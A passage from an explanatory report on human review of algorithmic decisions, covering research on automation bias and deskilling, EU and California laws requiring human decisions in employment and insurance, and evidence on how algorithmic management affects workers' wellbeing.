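The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. The results do not rule out a modest loss among experienced doctors, whose odds of finding a growth could have been from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study, which also allowed for differences between patients, estimated that the odds were 31% lower, with a range of 11% to 47% lower. These ranges overlap, so the two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest, although the comparison is rough because they made different adjustments and counted different kinds of growth. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation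 of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, but they compared only six doctors.

Loss of skill is easy to confuse with other changes over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines two effects that a trial should measure separately. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost an algorithm after using it for some time with people who never had it. The habituation effect compares people who have used it all along with people who are seeing it for the first time. A reviewer could stop reading cases while the algorithm is running and still be able to decide them alone. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which people start and stop using the algorithm at different, randomly chosen times. Of the 274 randomised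 trials they reviewed, only 51 addressed how behaviour changes over repeated use.

### A human limit, or a badly designed job?

Defenders of human review can reply that most reviewers have never had a fair chance to catch mistakes. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know what they were responsible for and where the AI tended to go wrong, and to spend their time on borderline cases where their judgement would make a difference.

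Sterz and colleagues, cited by Faas and colleagues, argue that reviewers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. Employers can influence all four. An official who has 200 cases a day, no access to the file and a manager who asks about every reversal will fail largely because of these working conditions, not human psychology.

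Poor working conditions cannot fully explain why reviewers miss errors. The doctors in Pakistan had training, 75 minutes for six cases and complete freedom to ignore the AI, and the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment earned more for accurate predictions. Both groups still let errors through. But the cardiologists usually caught the AI's fabrications, and hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores in their everyday work. Those two groups had something to check the output against, such as a patient's scan or a caller's account. The mammogram readers also had images to check and were still misled, but by a system that the researchers had set up to win their trust.

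An experiment could separate these explanations by varying time and information independently. An agency could randomly give reviewers either 2.4 or 12 minutes a case, then give half of each group only the algorithm's data and the other half the full file and a phone number for the person concerned. It would plant the same errors in every reviewer's cases. If more time alone raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 80%, the caseload was the main problem. If only the reviewers with the full file did better, the cause was missing information. If neither made much difference, Green's view that people cannot do this job reliably would have much stronger support. The experiment would need to run for months, since a reviewer who reads every file in the first week may no longer do so by the tenth.

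## What must a legally required human decision contain?

Although reviewers often miss an algorithm's mistakes, legislators keep requiring human decisions, partly because a person can answer for the outcome. But if a law requires a human decision without defining one, an organisation can comply by having someone sign the algorithm's recommendation.

In 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise fully automated process in which people serve only as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism", as SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains. A person's signature makes the machine's decision legally a human one, so rules written for automated decisions no longer apply. The person affected can then have fewer rights than if the organisation had openly left the decision to the software.

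### Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore

In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board about a worker dismissed from a warehouse in Baltimore. The letter described a system that tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". The Verge published the letter in 2019. Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed employees, and said supervisors could override the process. According to SmarterArticles, the company said it had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, at a site with about 2,500 full-time staff.

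Both accounts could be true if software issued every notice and supervisors had the power to stop any of them. To judge whether these were human decisions, we would need to know how often supervisors used that power and what they looked at before deciding, and we can't learn either from the number of dismissals.

An invented case makes it easier to compare the laws. A warehouse's software flags a worker for too much idle time. A supervisor opens the record, sees the idle minutes the software counted, and approves the dismissal in two minutes. But the worker's scanner was broken for half the shift. The maintenance log would have shown this, and the worker could have explained it, but the supervisor consulted neither.

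### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as dismissal. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

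If the supervisor's approval counts as a human decision, the worker loses both the general protection and the right to contest the result under Article 22. European data protection authorities have issued guidance to prevent this. Under this guidance, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

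Two sets of rulings from 2023 made it harder to avoid the law by arguing that a decision was not "solely" automated. In the first, a bank refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

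According to the German court that referred the SCHUFA case, banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with low scores. Such close agreement between scores and decisions is a warning sign, but it is a poor legal test by itself because a very accurate tool would also produce it. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so a court would have to extend it to cover an employer that scores its own staff.

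In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in closing drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court also applied Article 22 to scores and profiles that affected which drivers were offered rides.

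The warehouse supervisor's two-minute approval would probably not count as a human decision under the Amsterdam court's reasoning. The worker would regain the rights in Article 22, but only after finding out how the employer made the decision and persuading a court. The Uber drivers won on appeal, more than two years after they sued.

### Europe's rules for the people who oversee the software

The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's tools and working conditions. It classes software as high-risk if employers use it for purposes such as hiring, promotion, dismissal or monitoring performance, with some exceptions. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with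 the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and other listed uses. Even then, the Act will not generally require anyone to examine each case. The warehouse could comply by giving a trained supervisor a working override button, even if the supervisor never uses it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match separately.

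The Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closer to regulating the decision itself. It protects people who find work through digital platforms such as Uber, including the self-employed. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any equally harmful decision. The people overseeing the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

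Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker a written statement of reasons no later than the day a suspension or closure takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

A platform could still claim that a supervisor who clicked "approve" had made the decision. But the worker would learn that the reason was idle time and could tell the reviewer about the scanner. The right to a review therefore lets the worker supply information that neither the software nor the supervisor had, without going to court.

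Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Directives bind governments, so in a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce these articles directly against a private platform. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the driver may have a claim for damages against the state.

### California's SB 947, step by step

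Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, published in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system broadly. The term includes any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that materially affects people and produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace a person's judgement. The act covers both public and private employers.

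An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The law does not define "primarily". In the warehouse example, the supervisor looked only at idle time, so the employer clearly relied at least primarily on the system. If the file had also contained a lukewarm appraisal from last year, the employer could claim that it had weighed both and so did not have to have the decision corroborated or notify the worker.

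The burden of proof makes it harder for employers to escape the rules that way. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. However, this clause first refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from earlier drafts, and lawyers may argue about whether the clause covers every dismissal.

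The corroboration can be minimal. The reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, or other supporting information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Because the law lists these as alternatives, the supervisor may be able to corroborate the idle-time score by looking at the idle minutes again. The law does not require the reviewer to have particular training or enough time, or to speak to the employee.

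Rereading the original data can reveal mistakes in calculation but not in measurement. Suppose the software flags 100 workers for idle time, and 10 of them had broken scanners. A reviewer who rereads the scanner data will confirm all 100 cases, because the data contain the same fault as the score. A reviewer who also checks the maintenance log could find the 10.

The law is firmer about failed corroboration. The employer may not use the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A supervisor who notices the broken scanner therefore has a legal reason to stop the dismissal, even if a manager wants to go ahead.

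The employee learns about the software only when they are told the decision. A separate notice in plain language must then state that the employer primarily relied on an automated system and that a human corroborated its output. The notice must also name someone to contact, and mention the ban on retaliation and the employee's right to a description of the data about them that the system used. The law gives the employee no right to a copy of the data, a statement of reasons or a second review. The dismissed warehouse worker could tell the contact person about the scanner, but that person would have no duty to reopen the case.

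California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a court counted each of 300 unlawful dismissals as one violation, the penalties would total $150,000. Courts can also order an employer to stop a practice, and the law allows for punitive damages and legal fees. But workers cannot sue under the law themselves, as Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco quoted by SmarterArticles, points out. Enforcement therefore depends on how many cases public officials have the time and money to bring.

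### What changed after the veto

Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, reproduces his veto message. Newsom accepted that automated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought that customer ratings could help employers reward good staff, and that SB 7 restricted the use of these ratings too broadly.

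The table compares the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) with SB 947 as it stood in June 2026 and as enacted.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | At least 30 days before a new system starts | None | None |
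| Reviewer's duty | Review the output and any other relevant information | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, if necessary with the system's own data |
| Access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months, plus the output and the supporting evidence | Description of the data used |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No such limit | No such limit |
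| Uncorroborated output | No express ban on using it | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |

The requirement for an independent investigation would have done the most to prevent quasi-automation, because the supervisor would have had to look beyond the idle-time record. The last amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates to 21 August, removed it. A draft from earlier in the year would also have let workers sue.

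SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about quotas and the data behind them before the software affected anyone. A worker who knew that the system counted every idle scanner as idle time could have reported the fault on the day it happened. However, the bill required the reviewer to consider other information only "if any" was relevant, and it had no equivalent of the rule that puts the burden of proof on the employer.

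### Insurers' denials and the licensed reviewer

California defines the human decision more strictly in health insurance. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

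A similar rule for the warehouse would require a supervisor to consider the maintenance log and the worker's explanation, among other things. A supervisor who looked only at the idle minutes would then be breaking the law, though the same review might comply with SB 947.

Requiring a licensed professional to consider a list of documents doesn't guarantee that they will give them proper attention. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. It said the process sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, because the treatment had already taken place. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, but a regulator can check the insurer's records against the law's list of documents. If the records show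 that the doctor never opened the patient's history, the regulator can conclude that the doctor did not consider it.

No good evidence yet shows whether SB 1120 has changed insurers' decisions. California already allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, so the law may have changed little in practice. A useful study would compare how often insurers denied care before and after January 2025, and how often independent reviewers overturned those denials. A fall in denials would not be enough to show that doctors were catching more of the software's mistakes, because insurers might instead be approving weak claims to save time.

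California has since extended the idea beyond insurance. On 30 September, Newsom signed AB 1979 (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026), which requires licensed health professionals, rather than AI, to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice. On the same day, he vetoed two other AI bills that would have protected health workers (Johnson, 2026).

### The laws side by side

| | When it applies | What the human must do | What the affected person gets | Enforcement |
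|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Intervene on request, where a contract or consent allows the automated decision | Right to give their view and contest the decision | Regulators' fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; private lawsuits |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 for employment | Oversee the system, with the power to override it | Notice that the system is in use | Regulators' fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
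| Platform Work Directive | Automated monitoring and decisions on digital platforms | Take decisions to suspend or close accounts | Written reasons and a review within two weeks | Data protection authorities, other national bodies and courts |
| SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software, from July 2027 | Corroborate the decision | Notice afterwards and a description of the data | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors; $500 per violation |
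| SB 1120 | Insurers' use of software to judge medical necessity | Decide after considering the patient's individual case | A decision by a licensed professional | State insurance regulators |

The GDPR is most exposed to quasi-automation because human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Courts have to judge whether the involvement was real, and the Amsterdam court showed that they can. SB 947 avoids this problem because its duties still apply after a human gets involved. But it requires so little of the human that documented rubber-stamping may satisfy it. No court has yet interpreted "corroborate", and a judge could decide that repeating the software's own figures is not enough.

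The Platform Work Directive lets workers challenge a decision with new facts, while SB 1120 specifies which facts the reviewer must consider from the start. A worker who is afraid or has already left may never request a review, so a duty to consider the facts beforehand protects more people. It also costs more, because it applies to every case, not just disputed ones.

### What employers and unions say about SB 947

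A coalition of business groups told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 947 would affect businesses of every size and even low-risk software. It predicted high compliance costs, expensive lawsuits over small mistakes and less investment in tools that could reduce bias. Hospitals, cities, counties and school administrators also opposed the bill. After the signing, Danielle Ochs, an employers' lawyer, complained of "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool", as quoted by SmarterArticles.

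The coalition was criticising the stricter June version. The enacted law has no independent investigation and no private lawsuits, which should reduce the cost. Its definition still covers a lot of ordinary software, but most of its duties apply only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone mainly because of the software's output. A shop that uses statistical software to plan shifts does not have to notify its staff under this law. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

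The time needed for review depends heavily on what counts as discipline, which the law does not define. If a warehouse dismisses 300 people in a year and spends an hour checking each case, the work takes 300 hours, or less than eight weeks for one person. If six automated warnings precede each dismissal and each warning also needs an hour's check, the total rises to 2,100 hours, roughly one full-time job. A site with 2,500 staff can manage that, but a small employer without a personnel department would find the paperwork harder.

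Unions and their allies argued that AI bosses were already common. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with CVs, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. A commercial survey like this is weak evidence of how often software dismisses people.

The unions' better argument is that someone who loses a job because of a broken scanner suffers serious harm, while an hour's check costs the employer little. This holds however common the practice is. It also implies that the check should include the maintenance log, which the enacted law does not require. Unions can try to negotiate better rules, because SB 947 lets a collective agreement replace the law's rules if it explicitly waives them, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic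 management.

Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list, including a ban on software that infers employees' emotions. Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, welcomed the laws but told Johnson there was still work to do on human oversight.

### Proposals for all workers in the EU

The Platform Work Directive protects a courier who works through an app, but not a warehouse employee whose software does much the same as that app. On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law covering every worker and employer in the EU (*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025).

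Under the resolution, a human would always decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay and discipline, and those decisions would be subject to human review. Reviewers would need competence, training and the authority to override the software. Workers could demand an explanation of any decision that software had "taken or substantially supported" if it affected essential aspects of their job, such as their tasks, hours or pay. They could request a review if they thought the decision had infringed their rights. If the review confirmed this, the employer would have to compensate the worker and take the necessary steps, which could include changing or withdrawing the system.

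Because of the phrase "substantially supported", a supervisor's signature would not take the decision outside the law. The resolution also states that oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise", but unlike SB 1120, it does not list the evidence a reviewer has to consider. In the warehouse example, the worker would probably have to request the explanation and the review before anyone heard about the scanner.

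A rule that covers all software supporting such decisions is open to the objection that Newsom made to SB 7. The Parliament tried to anticipate this objection by asking for duties proportionate to an employer's size and the level of risk. It also wants the Commission to assess the effects on competitiveness and small firms before proposing anything.

The resolution is not binding, and the Parliament cannot introduce the law itself. The Commission could include these rules in its planned Quality Jobs Act. It began consulting employers and unions about the Act in December 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. The Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, and if it were a directive, member states would need time to put it into national law. The deadline for doing so under the Platform Work Directive is December 2026, five years after the Commission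 proposed it.

### Do European laws explain the gap with the United States?

In the OECD's 2024 survey of managers, 67% of US firms used software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The GDPR, which had applied for six years by then, is a possible but unproven explanation. Wider use of management software in the US explains only part of the gap. Evaluation tools were used by 90% of US firms and 35% of firms in the European countries. If every firm that sanctioned workers with software was among these, about three in four US firms with an evaluation tool did so, compared with one in nine in the European countries.

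But other differences could produce the same pattern. US employers can usually dismiss workers without giving a reason, whereas European employers generally need one that will stand up in court, and would need it even without Article 22. European works councils and unions can also obstruct a system, sometimes through co-determination. Only 11% of firms in Japan, which is outside the EU, had any evaluation tool, so the figure can be low without European law.

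The answers may also differ from what firms do. A manager in Germany who knows that automated sanctions are legally risky may be less willing to report them, or may describe the same software as advice to a supervisor. If so, part of the gap would reflect quasi-automation, in which similar scores lead to similar warnings but a European manager signs them.

California could provide better evidence after July 2027. Researchers could compare employers there with similar employers in neighbouring states, before and after SB 947 takes effect. They would need to record how often reviewers rejected the software's output, what information they consulted and how many dismissals later proved mistaken. If reviewers consulted only the original data and dismissals continued as before, the law would have done little more than require a signature.

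## How does algorithmic management affect employees' wellbeing, and do limits on it help?

Algorithmic management can wear people down without making any decision that the law would require a human to check. A rule about dismissals helps the warehouse worker with the broken scanner only after they have been fired because of the software's warnings. On every shift before that, the same software counts idle minutes, picks the next task and may set the pace.

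### High demands, little control

Work psychologists often explain strain by the balance between a job's demands and the worker's control over how to meet them. In the sociologist Robert Karasek's 1979 model, fast or difficult work is most stressful for people who have little say in how they do it. Later models add other things that help people cope, such as support from colleagues and fair rewards.

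Software can raise the demands on employees while reducing their control over their work. A nurse with 12 jobs to do in a shift might do the heaviest early, leave the paperwork for a quiet hour and help a colleague in between. If a system hands out 14 jobs one by one, each with a time limit, the nurse has more to do and has lost these usual ways of coping. A system that shared the work more evenly between nurses and let them choose the order would reduce demands and increase control.

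Managers easily overlook the work of checking unreliable output. If an agency gives a social worker five more cases a month because software now drafts the assessments, the social worker has to find the errors in those drafts in whatever time is left.

The table separates four functions of management software. The percentages come from AIM-WORK, a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

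| Function | Share of EU workers reporting it | How it could cause strain |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Automatic shifts or rosters: 24% | Irregular hours, short notice, too little rest |
| Task direction | Automatic allocation of tasks: 21%; automated instructions: 10%; automatic speed of work: 5% | Faster work, less say over order and method |
| Monitoring | Digital recording of working hours: 37% | Constant observation, fewer informal breaks |
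| Evaluation | Points or prizes: 13%; rankings against colleagues: 12%; cancelled shifts after low scores: 7% | Competition, fear of losing work |

Scheduling can cause strain even if total hours stay the same. Union Syndicale's *Job Quality and Digitalisation* explains that software can divide work into small units of time and match them to changing staffing needs. An eight-hour day may then become two short shifts separated by an unpaid gap that is too short for the employee to go home.

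### What the European surveys found

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed AIM-WORK and found that workers under algorithmic management generally had less autonomy, more difficulty taking breaks and more stress. Using software to set how people carry out tasks, or how fast, had the strongest links with low discretion and intense work. These outcomes tended to be worse for workers exposed to several algorithmic management practices.

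Job quality also varies with the type of monitoring. Using the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that workers tracked by cameras, wearable sensors or GPS had less autonomy, more intense work and more unsocial hours, whether or not their workplace also used algorithmic management. Monitoring of computer activity had either no link or a modest negative link with job quality. This may be because a driver with a GPS tracker cannot stop without leaving a record, while an office worker whose employer logs emails can still get up for a coffee.

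The 2025 report by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues estimates the size of these differences by comparing three groups with workers who use digital tools but face little or no monitoring or algorithmic management. The figures are in standard deviations and are adjusted for country, sector, occupation, age, sex, income and several other factors.

| Combination of practices | Share of workers | Stress | Autonomy | Flexible hours |
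|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer monitoring and automated evaluation | 9% | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.10 |
| Physical monitoring and automated direction | 7% | +0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| All four | 2% | +0.18 | −0.30 | −0.17 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, the average worker under all four practices would report more stress than about 57% of the comparison group and less autonomy than about 62% of it. The difference is modest for stress and larger for autonomy. Adding up the first two rows would predict less than 0.1 for stress and about −0.14 for autonomy, so the full combination seems worse than its parts added together. But most stress at work has other sources. Even with all the other factors included, the model explained only 4% of the variation in stress.

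The EU averages also conceal differences between countries. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another analysis of AIM-WORK, found the negative links almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western countries, job quality was generally no worse under algorithmic management. The paper credits labour market institutions with preventing harm in the West. That is plausible, but employers in different countries may also buy different software and use it for different tasks.

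Reviews of the wider literature are more pessimistic. In *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 publications from 2022 to 2024 for PEROSH, a partnership of European occupational safety institutes. They conclude that algorithmic management increases workload and time pressure while reducing workers' control and contact with colleagues. One of the larger studies, by the EU's safety agency, used a survey of 27,250 workers. Each additional point on its scale of algorithmic management was associated with a 21% rise in psychosocial risks, such as time pressure, and a 16.5% rise in health problems.

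Martín and colleagues found their scientific articles by searching one database for the term "algorithmic management". Researchers who are worried about a practice may be more likely to use that term, and the search would miss studies of work schedules that use other words. The review also combines ordinary workplaces with platform work, where conditions are often harsher.

### Does the software cause the strain?

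Employers may introduce management software where work is already hard. For example, 60% of lorry drivers in AIM-WORK had a tracking system in their vehicle. Lorry drivers often work long hours and at night, and removing the tracker would not change those hours.

A simple comparison of pay is misleading. Workers under all four practices earned about half a standard deviation less than the comparison group, but the gap disappeared once Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues controlled for occupation, sector and the other factors. The gap in stress shrank only from 0.23 to 0.18, so the type of job does not fully explain it, but a factor that the survey did not measure still could. For instance, an understaffed warehouse might buy software to speed people up, but the work there would have been stressful without it.

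AIM-WORK also relies on one interview with each person. Stressed workers may notice the software more, while workers who do not know about it, such as the Indian doctors whose managers watched their performance on a hidden dashboard, cannot report it. Workers who found the software unbearable may have left before the interview. A better study would follow the same people as their employer introduced the software at different sites in random order.

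Experiments with AI managers offer some causal evidence. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five preregistered studies, in some of which a manager built on the language model GPT-3 gave live instructions and feedback. Participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a short study cannot show how people feel after a year. The review also cites research in which people reacted more negatively to AI managers in a survey than when working under one.

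Findings from platforms such as delivery apps are plentiful but hard to apply to ordinary jobs. In a European survey of people who work remotely through online platforms, three-quarters said their time was constantly tracked and half said their screens were monitored, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, discusses the same survey in *Algorithmic control* and likens the resulting competition for rankings to a perpetual tournament.

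*Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a Eurofound literature review (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), points to two differences between platforms and ordinary workplaces. Software in ordinary workplaces more often supports a human manager, who can make exceptions. But platform workers can sometimes get around the system, for example by faking their GPS location, and employees with a supervisor nearby have less room to do so. Studies of platform workers could therefore overstate or understate the harm to employees.

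### Nurses, radiologists, social workers and call-centre staff

There is less research on professionals than on drivers and warehouse staff, and much of it concerns the quality of professionals' decisions rather than their health. The child-welfare caseworkers who called themselves "data brokers" described a loss of control that fits the theory well, but they were interviewed at a single agency and nobody measured their strain. For nurses, AIM-WORK shows only that automated direction is more common than average in the health sector and automated evaluation is less common.

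The largest study of radiologists, published by Liu, Ding and colleagues in 2024, surveyed 6,726 of them in China in 2023. Among those who regularly used AI, 40.9% met the criteria for burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of burnout were 20% higher for AI users, and the link was stronger among radiologists with heavy workloads or a low opinion of AI. The AI may have added to their work, since someone has to check its findings. The busiest hospitals may also have been the first to buy it.

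Call centres use more algorithmic management than most workplaces. In AIM-WORK, software set the speed of work for 15% of call centre staff, compared with 5% of all workers. It ranked 32% of call centre staff against their colleagues, compared with 12% of all workers. These figures come from only 69 people, so they are rough.

Call centres also provide good evidence that AI can make a job more pleasant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, and their customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. However, the assistant helped agents rather than giving them orders. If the employer responded by raising the target from 10 issues an hour to 11.5, the average agent would work as hard as before, and those who gained less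 would work harder.

Algorithms can also remove tedious work. A predictive tool spared French emergency doctors much of their daily search for free beds. The AIM-WORK results suggest that monitoring and evaluation in offices do not necessarily make people more stressed, at least on average. Clear rules may also help. In *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), a study of gig workers, good personnel practices improved performance most where algorithmic control was either low or both high and easy to understand. The link between those practices and wellbeing hardly varied with the level of control.

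### Stable schedules and minimum rest

Limits on scheduling have the best evidence because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. Starting in late 2015, Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and colleagues studied 28 stores of the clothing retailer Gap around San Francisco and Chicago, randomly choosing 19 to introduce more stable schedules and using the other 9 for comparison. All 28 gave staff two weeks' notice and stopped using on-call shifts, for which people keep a day free without knowing whether they will work. The 19 stores also made shift times more regular, kept hours similar from week to week, let staff swap shifts through an app and aimed to give some part-timers at least 20 hours a week.

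According to the results published in 2022, productivity in those stores rose by 5.1%, as sales increased by 3.3% and labour hours fell by 1.8%. A separate report on health found that sleep quality improved by 6–8%. Stress fell among some groups, such as parents, but not among staff overall.

The comparison stores also gave two weeks' notice, so the trial measured the value of the extra stability, not of the notice. It cannot show which of the measures mattered most. The researchers also found that much of the instability came from head office changing promotions and deliveries at the last minute, rather than from swings in customer demand. Limits on the scheduling software would not have solved that problem.

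Several US cities legally require employers to keep workers' schedules stable. Since July 2017, Seattle has required large retail and food-service employers to post schedules 14 days ahead and to pay extra for many later changes. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) compared workers there with similar workers in cities without such a law, before and after Seattle's law took effect. Seattle workers' schedules became more predictable, and their sleep, happiness and financial security improved relative to the other workers. Another change in Seattle at the same time could explain part of this. But Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley found a similar improvement in sleep among working parents in Emeryville, California, using daily text-message surveys before and after a scheduling law took effect there. The parents' total hours of work stayed roughly the same, so the law did not seem to reduce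 their pay.

Djupedal, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of more rest between shifts at a Norwegian hospital. They randomly assigned 66 units, with about 1,300 healthcare workers, either to keep their usual rosters or to reduce "quick returns", which leave less than 11 hours between shifts. Over six months, the average number of quick returns fell from 13 to 7 in the units assigned to reduce them and from 13 to 12 in the others. Insomnia and daytime sleepiness improved by 0.13 and 0.14 standard deviations, but work-related fatigue did not change.

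Those effects are small, but the hospital trial only halved the number of quick returns. They are about as large as the differences in stress between groups in AIM-WORK, and random assignment makes it much more likely that the rosters caused them. The trial's findings and the scheduling laws do not depend on whether a person or a program draws up the roster. An employer can enter the rule into the software as a condition that every schedule must meet.

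### Quotas in warehouses

A quota can effectively take away breaks that workers are formally allowed. A packer who must handle 300 items an hour for eight hours has to handle 2,400 in total. If fetching water, using the toilet and clearing a jam take half an hour, the packer must handle 320 items an hour for the rest of the shift, so skipping the water makes it easier to keep up.

California's law on warehouse quotas, AB 701, took effect in January 2022. It covers companies with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. Employers must tell workers their quotas in writing and may not set a quota that prevents them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. The law sets no maximum speed, so a quota of 320 items an hour is legal if workers can meet it and still do all of these. An inspector therefore has to find out how workers spend their time.

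In June 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for about 59,000 violations at two warehouses, mostly for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas and assessed workers partly by comparing them with their colleagues. The Commissioner argued that this was just the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. A relative target can be worse for workers than a fixed one. If the slowest 5% get a warning each week, someone always gets one, and everyone who speeds up to avoid it raises the standard for the rest.

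The fines show that the state enforces the law, but not whether workers are healthier. Evidence on injuries and strain is much weaker for quota laws than for scheduling laws. Researchers could compare injury rates before and after 2022 at covered warehouses and at similar ones too small to be covered. They would also need to check whether employers had responded to the law by replacing people with robots, which would reduce injuries without making the remaining jobs easier. These laws concern warehouses, so they provide little guidance on how many patients or cases software may assign to a professional in an hour.

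### California's ban on inferring emotions

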